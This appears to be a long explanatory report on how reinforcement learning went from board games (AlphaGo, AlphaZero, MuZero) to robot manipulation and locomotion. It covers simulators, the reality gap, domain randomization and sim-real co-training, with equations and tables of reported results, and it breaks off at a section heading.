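# Reinforcement learning beyond games: from Go and chess to physical manipulation and collaboration

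## Reinforcement learning and how it mastered board games

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. Nobody tells it which action was right. In supervised learning, by contrast, a program learns to copy examples that people have labelled, such as the moves of expert players.

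Board games made reinforcement learning famous. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the match and the programs that followed. Those programs learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) without studying human games, and in hours or days they overtook the strongest programs of the time. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on experts to tune by hand how it evaluated positions, whereas the newer programs learned to evaluate positions themselves.

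Roboticists use methods from the same family, and people often cite the success of game programs at Go as a reason to expect that a machine could learn to assemble parts or help in a kitchen in much the same way. The strength of this argument depends on what the game programs did and what their designers could take for granted.

### The basic terms, in one chess position

In one chess position, White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on a2 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn, and White has 20 legal moves. One of them, rook to e8, is checkmate.

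The *agent* is whatever chooses the moves, here the program playing White. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In chess this includes the positions of the pieces, castling rights, repeated positions and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. An *action* is one legal move. The *reward* is a number that follows each action. In chess it is 0 until the game ends, then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. An *episode* is one complete trial from a starting state to an end, here one game.

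A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. It is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. An untrained network might give each of White's 20 moves a probability of about 5 percent, while a good one gives nearly all the probability to the rook move. A *value function* estimates the total reward the agent will collect from a situation onward. The estimate depends on the agent's policy. The position is worth +1 to a player who will see the mate, but much less to one who moves at random and mates one time in twenty.

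*Exploration* means trying actions that do not currently look best. An agent that always plays the move it rates highest may never try moving the rook, and so never learn that doing so wins. But if it only explores, it never uses what it has learned, so every reinforcement learning algorithm compromises between exploring and choosing the actions it rates highest.

The standard mathematical frame for all this is the *Markov decision process*. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a list of five things:

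$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; in board games it is 1. The agent's task is to find a policy that maximizes the expected value of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ over an episode. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Chess has a second player, but if the opponent's policy is fixed, $P$ can account for the opponent's replies.

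The definition also applies outside games. For a robot, the states can be joint angles and camera images, and the actions can be motor torques. Formally, the robot and the chess player face the same problem, which is a large part of why going from chess to robotics looks like a small step.

### Policy gradients and actor-critic learning

The most direct way to improve a policy is to play, see how the game ends, and make the moves of won games more likely and those of lost games less likely. This is *policy-gradient* learning. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, used it in the first AlphaGo. They changed the network's weights $\rho$ after each game according to

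$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

where $p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the move it played at turn $t$, and $z_t$ is +1 if that player went on to win and −1 if not. The derivative is the direction in weight space that makes the move more probable, and $z_t$ decides whether to go forwards or backwards along it. If White mates with the rook, the rook move gains probability, but so does every blunder that White made earlier in the same game. Only over many games do the blunders show up more often in losses and lose their credit. The method is simple and wasteful.

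*Actor-critic* learning reduces the waste by training two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic is a value function, and it supplies a verdict on each action without waiting for the end of the episode. After an action, the training program computes

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\, v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t)$$

which is the reward just received plus the critic's estimate of the new state, minus its estimate of the old one. A positive $\delta_t$ means that things went better than the critic expected, and the actor's update uses $\delta_t$ in place of the final result. Suppose that the critic rates White's position at 0.9, White plays a careless pawn move, and after Black's reply the rating is 0.1. The pawn move gets −0.8, even if White later wins. The critic learns from the same number, by shifting its old estimate towards the new one. The weakness is plain enough: a critic with wrong estimates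 teaches the actor wrong lessons. Robot learning relies heavily on both methods, partly because an actor can output continuous quantities such as torques as easily as it can rank 20 moves.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, shogi and Go, also has a policy and a value function, but it improves them differently, by using search. It starts with random weights and the rules of the game. All its experience comes from *self-play*, the training of an agent against, or together with, copies of itself. One network chooses the moves for both colours, so the opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure.

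The network takes in a position $s$ and gives two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ holds a probability for each move. For chess it has 4,672 entries, enough to encode any move of any piece from any square, and the program uses the rules to set the illegal ones to zero. The number $v$, between −1 and +1, is the expected result of the game.

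Before each move the program runs a *tree search*, which is a look ahead through possible sequences of moves. The type that AlphaZero uses is Monte Carlo tree search. In training it consists of 800 simulations per move. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and walks down a growing tree of imagined positions, and at every step it takes the move with the highest score

$$Q(s,a) + c\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

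$N(s,a)$ is the number of earlier simulations that tried move $a$ in position $s$, and the sum under the root counts the simulations that tried any move there. $Q(s,a)$ is the average value found in the simulations that tried $a$. $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the network assigned to $a$ when the search first reached $s$. The first term therefore favours moves that have led to good results, and the second favours moves that the network rated as probable but the search has rarely tried. The second term shrinks each time the search tries $a$. The factor $c$ sets the weight of exploration. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives it as 1.25 plus a logarithmic term, which adds only about 0.04 by the 800th simulation.

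When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program adds it, runs the network on it once, and carries $v$ back up the tree, updating $Q$ and $N$ for each move on that path. If the position ends the game, the program uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate.

Some invented numbers for the position above show how the rule can find a winning move that the network rates as unlikely. Suppose that a half-trained network gives the pawn move g3 a probability of 0.30 and the mating rook move only 0.02. After 64 simulations, the search has tried g3 forty times, with an average value of 0.10, and has never tried the rook move. With $c = 1.25$, g3 scores 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.17, and the rook move scores 0 + 0.20 = 0.20. If no other move scores higher, the 65th simulation plays the rook to e8, which is checkmate, and $Q$ for that move becomes 1. From then on, the move's score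 stays above 1 and nearly all the remaining simulations try it.

The program then chooses its actual move from the visit counts. It turns them into probabilities

$$\pi_a \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$$

and picks accordingly. With the "temperature" $\tau$ at 1, a move that received 80 percent of the visits has an 80 percent chance, which keeps the games varied. With $\tau$ close to 0 the most visited move is certain, and that is how AlphaZero plays in matches. During training the program also mixes random noise into the first-sight probabilities at the top of the tree, so that even moves the network has written off get an occasional trial.

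At the end of the game the rules give the outcome $z$: +1, 0 or −1. Each position from the game becomes a training example, and the program adjusts the weights so as to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c' \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error between the predicted result and the real one. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ equal the search's probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The third, scaled by a small constant $c'$, keeps the weights from growing large. In the example, the search put most of its visits on the rook move, so training will raise the 2 percent probability the network gave that move. The next search starts from better estimates, explores the important lines of play more deeply, and again gives the network a better target.

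The method depends on the search playing better than the network that guides it. In the AlphaGo Zero experiments, Silver and colleagues measured the gap on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points higher wins about three games in four. The network was rated 3,055 when it played its first choice without looking ahead, and 5,185 when it used search.

### Four programs, and what each one did without

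The first AlphaGo still learned from people. Silver and colleagues trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the expert's move 57 percent of the time. They then improved it by policy gradient, and the improved network won more than 80 percent of its games against the original. AlphaGo also replaced the hand-written evaluation of positions, which had never worked well in Go, with a second network that learned to predict the winner. When the researchers trained this value network on complete human games, it memorized the outcomes rather than learning to judge positions, because successive positions differ by one stone and share the same result. They fixed this by generating 30 million self-play games and training on a single position from each. In October 2015 the program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none.

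AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, learned without human games. It also dropped hand-made input features, the division into two networks, and "rollouts", the fast random games that older programs used to judge a position (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60 to 0 online. The second match is more telling because Master used almost the same algorithm and differed mainly in starting from human games and using hand-made features. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design purely on human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught player beat it within the first day of training.

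AlphaZero removed most of what was specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had turned each Go position into eight training examples by rotating and mirroring it, which does not change the position's meaning. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forward, so AlphaZero did not use it for any game. It used the same network design and nearly the same settings for every game, but trained a separate network for each. According to the 2017 preprint, it trained on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go.

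*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), the final version of the AlphaZero paper, published in *Science* in 2018, reports the match results. Against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, while examining about 60,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It won 91.2 percent of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo. In Go it won 61 percent of its games against AlphaGo Zero, but that opponent came from the shorter of two training runs, so the result does not show that AlphaZero surpassed the version trained for 40 days. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, treats AlphaZero as the first proof that a game program can be both general and strong.

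MuZero, from 2019, removed the rules from the search. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that AlphaZero's search had used them to find the position that follows a move, list the legal moves, and recognize the end of the game. MuZero replaces all three uses with a learned model. One network turns the observed position into a string of numbers called a "hidden state". A second takes a hidden state and a candidate move, and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third predicts a policy and a value from any hidden state. The model is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies correctly, five moves deep, so the hidden state does not have to look like a board or contain enough information to redraw one. With this model, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go.

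MuZero also set a record on 57 Atari video games, and its results there are relevant to messier settings. In Go, it kept improving when it searched up to a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations, which the researchers tentatively attributed to a less accurate model. MuZero also still relied on the rules in some ways. The real game ran in the background, supplying the legal moves for the actual position on the board and a flawless record of what followed from each move, for as many games as needed.

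### From the board to the physical world: six premises

The argument for extending these methods to robots has some merit. One algorithm mastered three rather different games, each successor needed less help than the last, and a program could even learn the rules. In Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh said AlphaGo Zero's results suggested that reinforcement learners "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". Schrittwieser and colleagues noted that the need for exact rules had kept planning algorithms out of robotics, and hoped that MuZero might change that. Silver and Hassabis were more guarded. They spoke of other "structured problems", giving protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials as examples.

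In its simplest form, the argument is that reinforcement learning mastered Go through trial and reward alone, and physical work is also a matter of trial and reward, so reinforcement learning can master physical work. The conclusion depends on the assumption that physical work resembles Go in whatever made the learning succeed. The six premises below spell out that assumption. They are this report's own analysis, though most have a basis in how the game programs work.

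1. *The learner has the exact rules.* AlphaZero's simulator never errs about what a move does. An imagined game 30 moves deep is as reliable as one move.

2. *Trials are nearly free and reset themselves.* AlphaZero's 44 million chess games took nine hours on 5,000 specialized chips, or roughly 1,350 games a second. To begin another, the computer writes the starting position into memory.

3. *The reward is the goal.* A chess player wants to win, and the rules define winning. Nobody has to invent a measurable stand-in for it.

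4. *The player sees everything and has time to think.* The board hides nothing, and the clock stands still for the world, if not for the player: no piece moves while the program runs its simulations. A robot that must send many motor commands every second has far less room for them.

5. *The other player is an opponent.* In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, perfect play guarantees at least the fair result against anybody, however odd their style. A copy of oneself is then a reasonable training partner. No such guarantee covers a partner, whose habits the learner has to fit.

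6. *Failure harms nobody.* Every decisive game of self-play is also a lost game, and AlphaZero's early play was random. It could lose millions of times at the cost of some electricity.

Silver and colleagues came close to saying some of this themselves. They called their approach most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, which covers the fifth premise and half of the fourth. They also listed the perfect rules among the knowledge that anyone adapting the approach to another game would have to replace. But they pointed out that algorithms first developed for games had later worked well in video games, robotics and industrial control.

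If a premise fails for robots, the conclusion may still be true, but Go no longer supports it, and the evidence has to come from experiments on robots. The premises also depend on each other. MuZero weakens the first by learning a model of the rules, but it could do so because the second held: it had an endless supply of correct games to learn from. Neither premise holds for a robot that must learn how its world works and can run only a limited number of trials. The fourth premise matters more than it may seem to, since the 2,130 Elo points between AlphaGo Zero's bare network and the full program came entirely from having time to search before each move.

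A well-known list of obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems provides an outside check on the six premises. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues at Google Brain and DeepMind compiled it in 2019, with data centres and recommender systems in mind as much as robots. They attributed the slow uptake of reinforcement learning outside research to the differences between experimental set-ups and real systems. The table lists their nine obstacles and the premises each one contradicts.

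| Obstacle in Dulac-Arnold and colleagues | Premise that it contradicts |
|---|---|
| Learning from fixed logs of some other controller | Trials are nearly free |
| Learning on the real system from few samples | Trials are nearly free |
| Continuous states and actions with many dimensions | None |
| Safety constraints that the system should never, or rarely, violate | Failure harms nobody |
| Tasks that are partly hidden, changing or random | The player sees everything; the rules are exact |
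| Rewards that are unspecified, multiple or sensitive to risk | The reward is the goal |
| Operators who want explanations of policies and actions | None |
| Decisions in real time, at the system's control frequency | The player has time to think |
| Long or unknown delays in actuators, sensors or rewards | The player sees everything and has time to think |

A robot has no sensor for wear in its own joints, so a slowly failing motor appears to the learning algorithm as a change in the rules of its environment. Even two robots of the same model behave differently. Logs from a well-run system contain almost no accidents, so they give a learner few examples of what to avoid. To measure data efficiency, the researchers propose counting the least data a method needs to reach a set standard. A year later, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges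 of real-world reinforcement learning*, defined the obstacles formally within the Markov decision process and built a set of simulated control tasks to study how they affect learning algorithms.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues treat the lack of good simulators, the closest match to the first premise, as a background condition that makes several of their nine challenges serious, not as one of the nine. Without a simulator, all the learning has to happen on the real machine, and safety matters from the first trial.

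Two of their obstacles, the need for explanations and continuous actions, do not correspond to any of the premises. Operators ask for explanations, but the lack of them was not a condition of AlphaGo's success. Leaving out continuous actions is harder to justify. A chess program picks from a finite list of moves, while the controller for an arm with seven joints sets seven numbers many times a second, so one could defend a seventh premise, that the moves form a list. It is omitted here because policy-gradient and actor-critic methods handle continuous actions directly, and the difficulty mainly affects tree search.

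None of the nine items on the 2019 list really matches the fifth premise. The list includes people only as operators who want explanations and as users of a recommender system, whose mental state the learner cannot observe. Mathematically, that mental state is another hidden variable, like the wear in a robot's joint. A colleague helping a robot carry a table is different because the colleague also watches the robot and adjusts to it.

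## Exact rules and approximate simulators

AlphaZero could compute exactly the position that a rook move would produce, because it had the rules of chess. Nobody can write an equally exact program for a robot's movements, so designers train robots in a *physics simulator*, which computes from masses, forces and contacts how bodies will move over the next few milliseconds. The real robot behaves somewhat differently, and roboticists call this difference the *reality gap*. Training a policy in a simulator and then running it on a physical robot is *sim-to-real transfer*, which is "zero-shot" if the robot needs no further training.

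So the first premise fails for practically every robot. But a policy trained in an inaccurate simulator can still succeed if the errors have little effect on the task, and engineers have found several ways to reduce that effect.

### Where simulators go wrong

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker et al., 2018) describes an OpenAI project that faced most of the sources of the gap at once. A five-fingered robot hand had to turn a block on its palm to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row. All the training took place in the MuJoCo simulator.

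The simulator treated the fingers and block as perfectly rigid, but real surfaces give a little when they touch, which changes how they grip and slide. The real block also sometimes snagged in a screw hole on the hand, which the simulation left out. The real hand moves its joints by pulling on tendons, with some slack whenever the direction reverses, while the simulated hand applied torque directly to the joints. Commands to the real hand also take effect after a delay.

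Sensor noise was a separate problem. The tracking cameras sometimes lost sight of a marker on a finger. The hand had touch sensors in its fingertips, but their readings also varied with temperature and air pressure, which would have been hard to simulate, so the researchers did not use them.

Appearance matters when the robot relies on cameras. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), the sequel to the block project, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a network to estimate a cube's position and orientation from computer-generated images. When the training images all had the same lighting and materials, the network's orientation estimates were off by about 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. Random guesses would be off by about 126 degrees on average.

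### What a one percent error can cost

A theorem called the *simulation lemma* limits how far a wrong simulator can mislead. Take two Markov decision processes, the real world and the simulator, with the same states, actions and discount $\gamma$, and with rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose that the rewards differ by at most $\epsilon_R$. Suppose also that in every state, the absolute differences between the real and the simulated probabilities of the next state add up to at most $\epsilon_T$. Then, for any policy, the real value $V$ and the simulated value $\hat V$ satisfy

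$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, the rewards are exact, and the simulator misplaces 1 percent of the probability at each step. Then $\epsilon_T$ is 0.02, because the sum counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus. The right-hand side comes to 99, and the highest value any policy can reach is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100. The guarantee is therefore almost uninformative, even though the simulator is 99 percent right at every step. This happens because of the square in the second term. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the damage from wrong transitions grows with the square of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, while the damage from wrong rewards grows only in proportion to it.

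Part of this weakness comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, noticed that it lets the simulator misplace fresh probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They corrected the bookkeeping and obtained

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

which gives 49.7 for the same numbers. No smaller bound can hold in general, because they also constructed a pair of worlds that differ by exactly this much. Their example translates easily into robotics. A hand earns one point for each step in which it holds a cube. In the simulator it never drops the cube, so the value is 100. In reality the cube slips out in 1 percent of steps and stays on the floor, and the value is about 50. At 12 decisions a second, the rate of OpenAI's hand, the hand would still be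 holding the cube after eight seconds in little more than a third of attempts.

The possible loss is larger when a policy is learned in the simulator, because the learner picks whichever policy scores best there. It may reject the best policy because the simulator underestimates its value, and choose a worse one whose value the simulator overestimates. Lobel and Parr show that the loss is at most the sum of these two errors, and so at most twice the bound, or 99.5 out of 100 here.

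These are worst cases, and the example assumes that a dropped cube stays dropped. If the robot could pick it up again, taking ten steps on average, the loss would fall from 49.7 to about 8. A simulator's errors therefore do the most harm in tasks where the robot can't recover from a mistake. A simulator also only has to be accurate in the states the robot actually reaches. A second version of the lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* splits the error into the bias of a learned model and the distance between the policy under evaluation and the policy that collected the model's data.

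*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that better proofs will not improve the general guarantee, and argues that any improvement has to come from the objective used to train the simulator. For a particular robot and task, the only way to find out whether a simulator is good enough is to try the policy on the robot.

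### Making the simulator more accurate

The oldest remedy is *system identification*, which means measuring the robot and adjusting the simulator to match. For the Rubik's Cube project, Akkaya and colleagues sent the same series of commands to the real hand and the simulated one while both moved freely in the air. They then tuned the simulator's parameters to minimize the root mean square difference between the recorded joint positions. The comparison also revealed a structural mistake in the simulator. The two outer joints of each finger are coupled, and in the old simulator they always turned by about the same amount, but on the real hand the inner one bends first. The researchers added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger, and performance improved significantly.

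They did much less work on the cube. Their model had 26 separate pieces and 66 degrees of freedom. It jammed too easily when the pieces were perfect cubes, so they bevelled the edges. Beyond that, they wanted only a plausible starting point.

When a motor's physics is too complicated to write as equations, engineers can use a neural network to simulate it. They run the robot, log the commands and the motors' responses, and train the network by supervised learning to predict the response from recent commands and joint movements. They then place the network inside the simulator, between the policy and the simulated joints. ETH Zurich used such a learned motor model in 2019 on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of reinforcement learning on real robots, counts that work among the first successes of "blind"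 walking, in which the robot senses only its own body. The policy transferred from the simulator to the robot without further training, on flat indoor floors, and ANYmal also learned to get up after a fall. MuZero went further and learned the whole model from data, an approach known in robotics as world models.

However, a less accurate simulator sometimes works better, because a policy cannot come to depend on details that its simulator leaves out. Tang and colleagues describe experiments by Truong and colleagues on legged robots navigating buildings. A simulator that ignored forces and left the leg movements to an existing controller ran faster than a detailed simulator, and its policies generalized better than those trained end-to-end in the detailed one.

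### Training in many simulators at once

*Domain randomization* gives up on finding the one right simulator. The designers choose a range for each uncertain quantity, the training program draws new values at the start of every episode, and the policy has to cope with whatever it gets. In symbols, the program looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\lambda \sim P_\phi}\left[V^{\pi}_{\lambda}\right]$$

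where $\lambda$ is a list of physical parameters, $P_\phi$ is the distribution from which the program draws them, and $V^{\pi}_{\lambda}$ is the policy's value in the simulator with those parameters. The hope is that the real robot will behave like one more draw.

For the block task, Andrychowicz and colleagues multiplied masses by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, friction by 0.7 to 1.3 and joint damping by 0.3 to 3. They varied the block's dimensions by up to 5 percent either way, tilted gravity slightly, and changed colours, lighting and camera positions in the images for the vision network. The simulated fingers were rigid, and changing the friction could not make them soft, so they also added crude stand-ins for effects that the simulator lacked: delays, slack in the motors, lost markers, and small random pushes on the block.

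To find out which of these mattered, they trained five policies, four of them without some or all of the variation, and ran each ten times on the real hand. They interleaved the trials in case the hand changed during the day.

| Training environment | Median turns in a row | Mean | Worst and best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All randomization | 13 | 18.8 | 1 and 50 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 1 and 45 |
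| No variation in physics | 2 | 3.5 | 1 and 7 |
| No stand-ins for missing effects | 2 | 3.5 | 0 and 16 |
| No randomization | 0 | 1.1 | 0 and 6 |

Ten trials are few, and the results vary widely within each row, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is too large to attribute to chance. Randomization made the transfer possible but did not close the gap between simulation and reality. In simulation, the fully randomized policy had a median of 50 turns, the most the test allowed. The median for an eight-sided prism was 30 turns in simulation and 5 in reality. A ball never got beyond a few turns, perhaps because the researchers had not randomized anything related to rolling.

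Robustness also required more training. Learning to turn the block in a single fixed simulator took about 3 years of simulated experience, while reaching the same level across all the randomized simulators took about 100 years, or 50 hours of computing time.

The policy was a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations. With memory, a policy can adapt to the weight of the block it is holding instead of using one compromise for heavy and light blocks. In 80 percent of cases, the researchers could tell from the network's internal state after five seconds of handling whether the block was larger or smaller than average. On the real hand, a policy without memory achieved a median of 3.5 turns.

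### Widening the ranges automatically

Researchers have to choose the ranges, and in 2018 that took months of manual tuning. The choice was also fragile. When Akkaya and colleagues put the 2018 policy back on the robot hand for their 2019 paper, it averaged 4 turns, down from 18.8. The network was the same, and they suspected that changes made to the hand and the simulator in the meantime had caused the drop.

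*Automatic domain randomization* starts training in a single simulator with measured values, so every parameter's range has zero width. From time to time the program sets one parameter to the upper or lower end of its current range, draws the others at random from theirs, and tests the policy. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them. If the average is above a fixed threshold, the program moves that end of the range outwards by one step, and if the average is below a second, lower threshold, it moves it inwards. The ranges therefore widen only as fast as the policy learns to handle them. By the end of training for the Rubik's Cube, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres.

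The researchers measured the total spread as the average logarithm of the widths,

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the ends of the $i$-th range. It came to 0.479 for their best Rubik's Cube policy, against at most −0.569 for ranges set by hand, which makes the automatic ranges nearly three times as wide for a typical parameter.

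On the block task, with equal training time, automatically set ranges gave a mean of 13.3 turns on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for hand-set ranges. The comparison slightly favors the automatic ranges, because nobody had retuned the hand-set ones for the modified hand.

An ordinary program computed the solution to the puzzle, since a Rubik's Cube, like chess, has exact rules. The hand only had to carry out the moves, and the researchers simplified even that by having it turn only the top face and flip the whole cube to bring another face to the top. In the tests, the hand started from a solved cube and had to produce a fixed, randomly generated scramble, which is as hard as undoing it. The scramble needed 43 steps, made up of 26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips. Each policy had ten trials.

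| Training | How the system sensed the faces | Mean steps | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best policy failed on the full scramble in eight of ten trials, even when sensors inside the cube tracked its state, and it never succeeded with cameras alone. Most scrambles need fewer turns, and the policy completed half of this one, including 15 face turns, in six trials. These rates are rough because there were so few trials. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 3 and 56 percent. The table also shows that automatic widening alone was not enough. After two weeks neither method got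 halfway, and the successes came only after months of training on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, with some 13,000 years of simulated experience.

The network again relied partly on memory. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the researchers wiped the network's memory mid-trial, the next flip slowed down and the following ones sped up again. The weights stayed fixed throughout, so training had partly taught the network how to identify which world it was in.

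### Teachers and critics that see the true state

A simulator can provide the full state of its simulated world, including quantities that no sensor on a robot can measure. *Privileged training* uses this information during learning, but the robot then runs without it.

In actor-critic learning, the critic can receive information that the actor lacks. In OpenAI's projects, the actor received noisy estimates of the fingertip and object positions, much as it would on the real hand. The critic also received the exact values, along with joint angles and speeds that the real hand could not measure reliably. This extra information lets the critic give the actor a better training signal. The critic is needed only in training, so it never has to run on the robot.

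The other form has two stages. A *teacher* policy first learns by reinforcement in a simulator that gives it the true shape of the ground and the forces under each foot. A *student* policy then learns by supervised training to choose the same actions as the teacher, using only what the robot's sensors would report, including recent history. The history makes this possible because it lets the student infer conditions that the robot can't sense directly. A robot has no sensor for ice, for example, but a foot that has just slid further than expected suggests that the ground is slippery. Copying the teacher is much easier for the student than learning to walk by trial and error with such limited information.

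ETH Zurich used this method to take ANYmal outdoors. According to Tang and colleagues, the 2020 work combined a teacher and a student with a curriculum that made the terrain harder as the policy improved, and the robot still could not see the ground ahead. In 2022 the group added a map of the terrain's height, which let the robot prepare for a step before touching it and made it faster and steadier on stairs. The map introduced another reality gap because real depth sensors make errors, so the researchers added noise to the simulated map.

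### Humanoids, hands and mixed training in 2025 and 2026

ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics and other makers of four-legged robots have reported using reinforcement learning in their products' walking controllers, for jobs such as industrial inspection. Two-legged robots came later. In a 2024 survey, Tang and colleagues found fewer papers on them and more limited abilities, though almost all the policies had gone straight from simulator to robot.

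Figure AI's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a commercial version of the method. The company says it gathered years of simulated experience in a few hours by running thousands of copies of its Figure 02 humanoid, each with different physical parameters, through trips, slips and shoves. Part of the reward was for imitating human walking. The company says the policy then worked on real robots without further training, and it shows ten of them walking with the same network. A separate controller corrects the motor torques about a thousand times a second to compensate for errors in the simulated motors. Figure AI reported no fall or success rates, so its claim that the robots walk robustly is supported only by its own statements and videos.

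Turning a cube is still a standard task for robot hands eight years after OpenAI's first paper on it. *EigenDEXplore* (2026), a study of how a robot hand should explore, still uses automatic domain randomization and trains each policy for 2 billion simulated frames. Its best method averaged 12.3 successful turns in a row under a fixed level of randomization. This result measures learning within the simulator, not how well the policies would transfer to a real hand.

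A different approach stops asking the simulator to do everything. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, mix simulated and real data. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large pretrained network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions. The researchers collected 20 to 50 human demonstrations of each task on a real robot arm and generated 1,000 more in a simulator, using the real ones as seeds. The model first learned to imitate both sets. Then it practised in the simulator by reinforcement learning, with the loss

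$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{real}})$$

The first term rewards success in the simulator. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes departures from the real demonstrations $\mathcal{D}_{\text{real}}$ and keeps the policy from drifting towards behaviour that works only in simulation. The table shows the average success on the real robot over four tabletop tasks, for two VLAs.

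| Model | Real demonstrations only | Real and simulated demonstrations | With reinforcement learning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 9.1% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| π0.5 | 26.7% | 45.9% | 66.1% |

Success rates for individual tasks differed widely from the averages. With the full method, π0.5 closed a drawer in every trial and opened one in 65 percent, but it pushed the cube named in the instruction in 18 percent. Shi and colleagues tested a single trained model for each condition, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training.

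A policy trained only in simulation, with heavy randomization of the scene's appearance, succeeded in 11 percent of pick-and-place trials on the real robot, compared with 81 percent for mixed training and 72 percent for real demonstrations alone. This test varied textures and not physics, so it is not evidence against the kind of randomization that OpenAI used. It does suggest that a few dozen real demonstrations can help more than extensive visual variety in simulation.

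### Why walking transferred before handling

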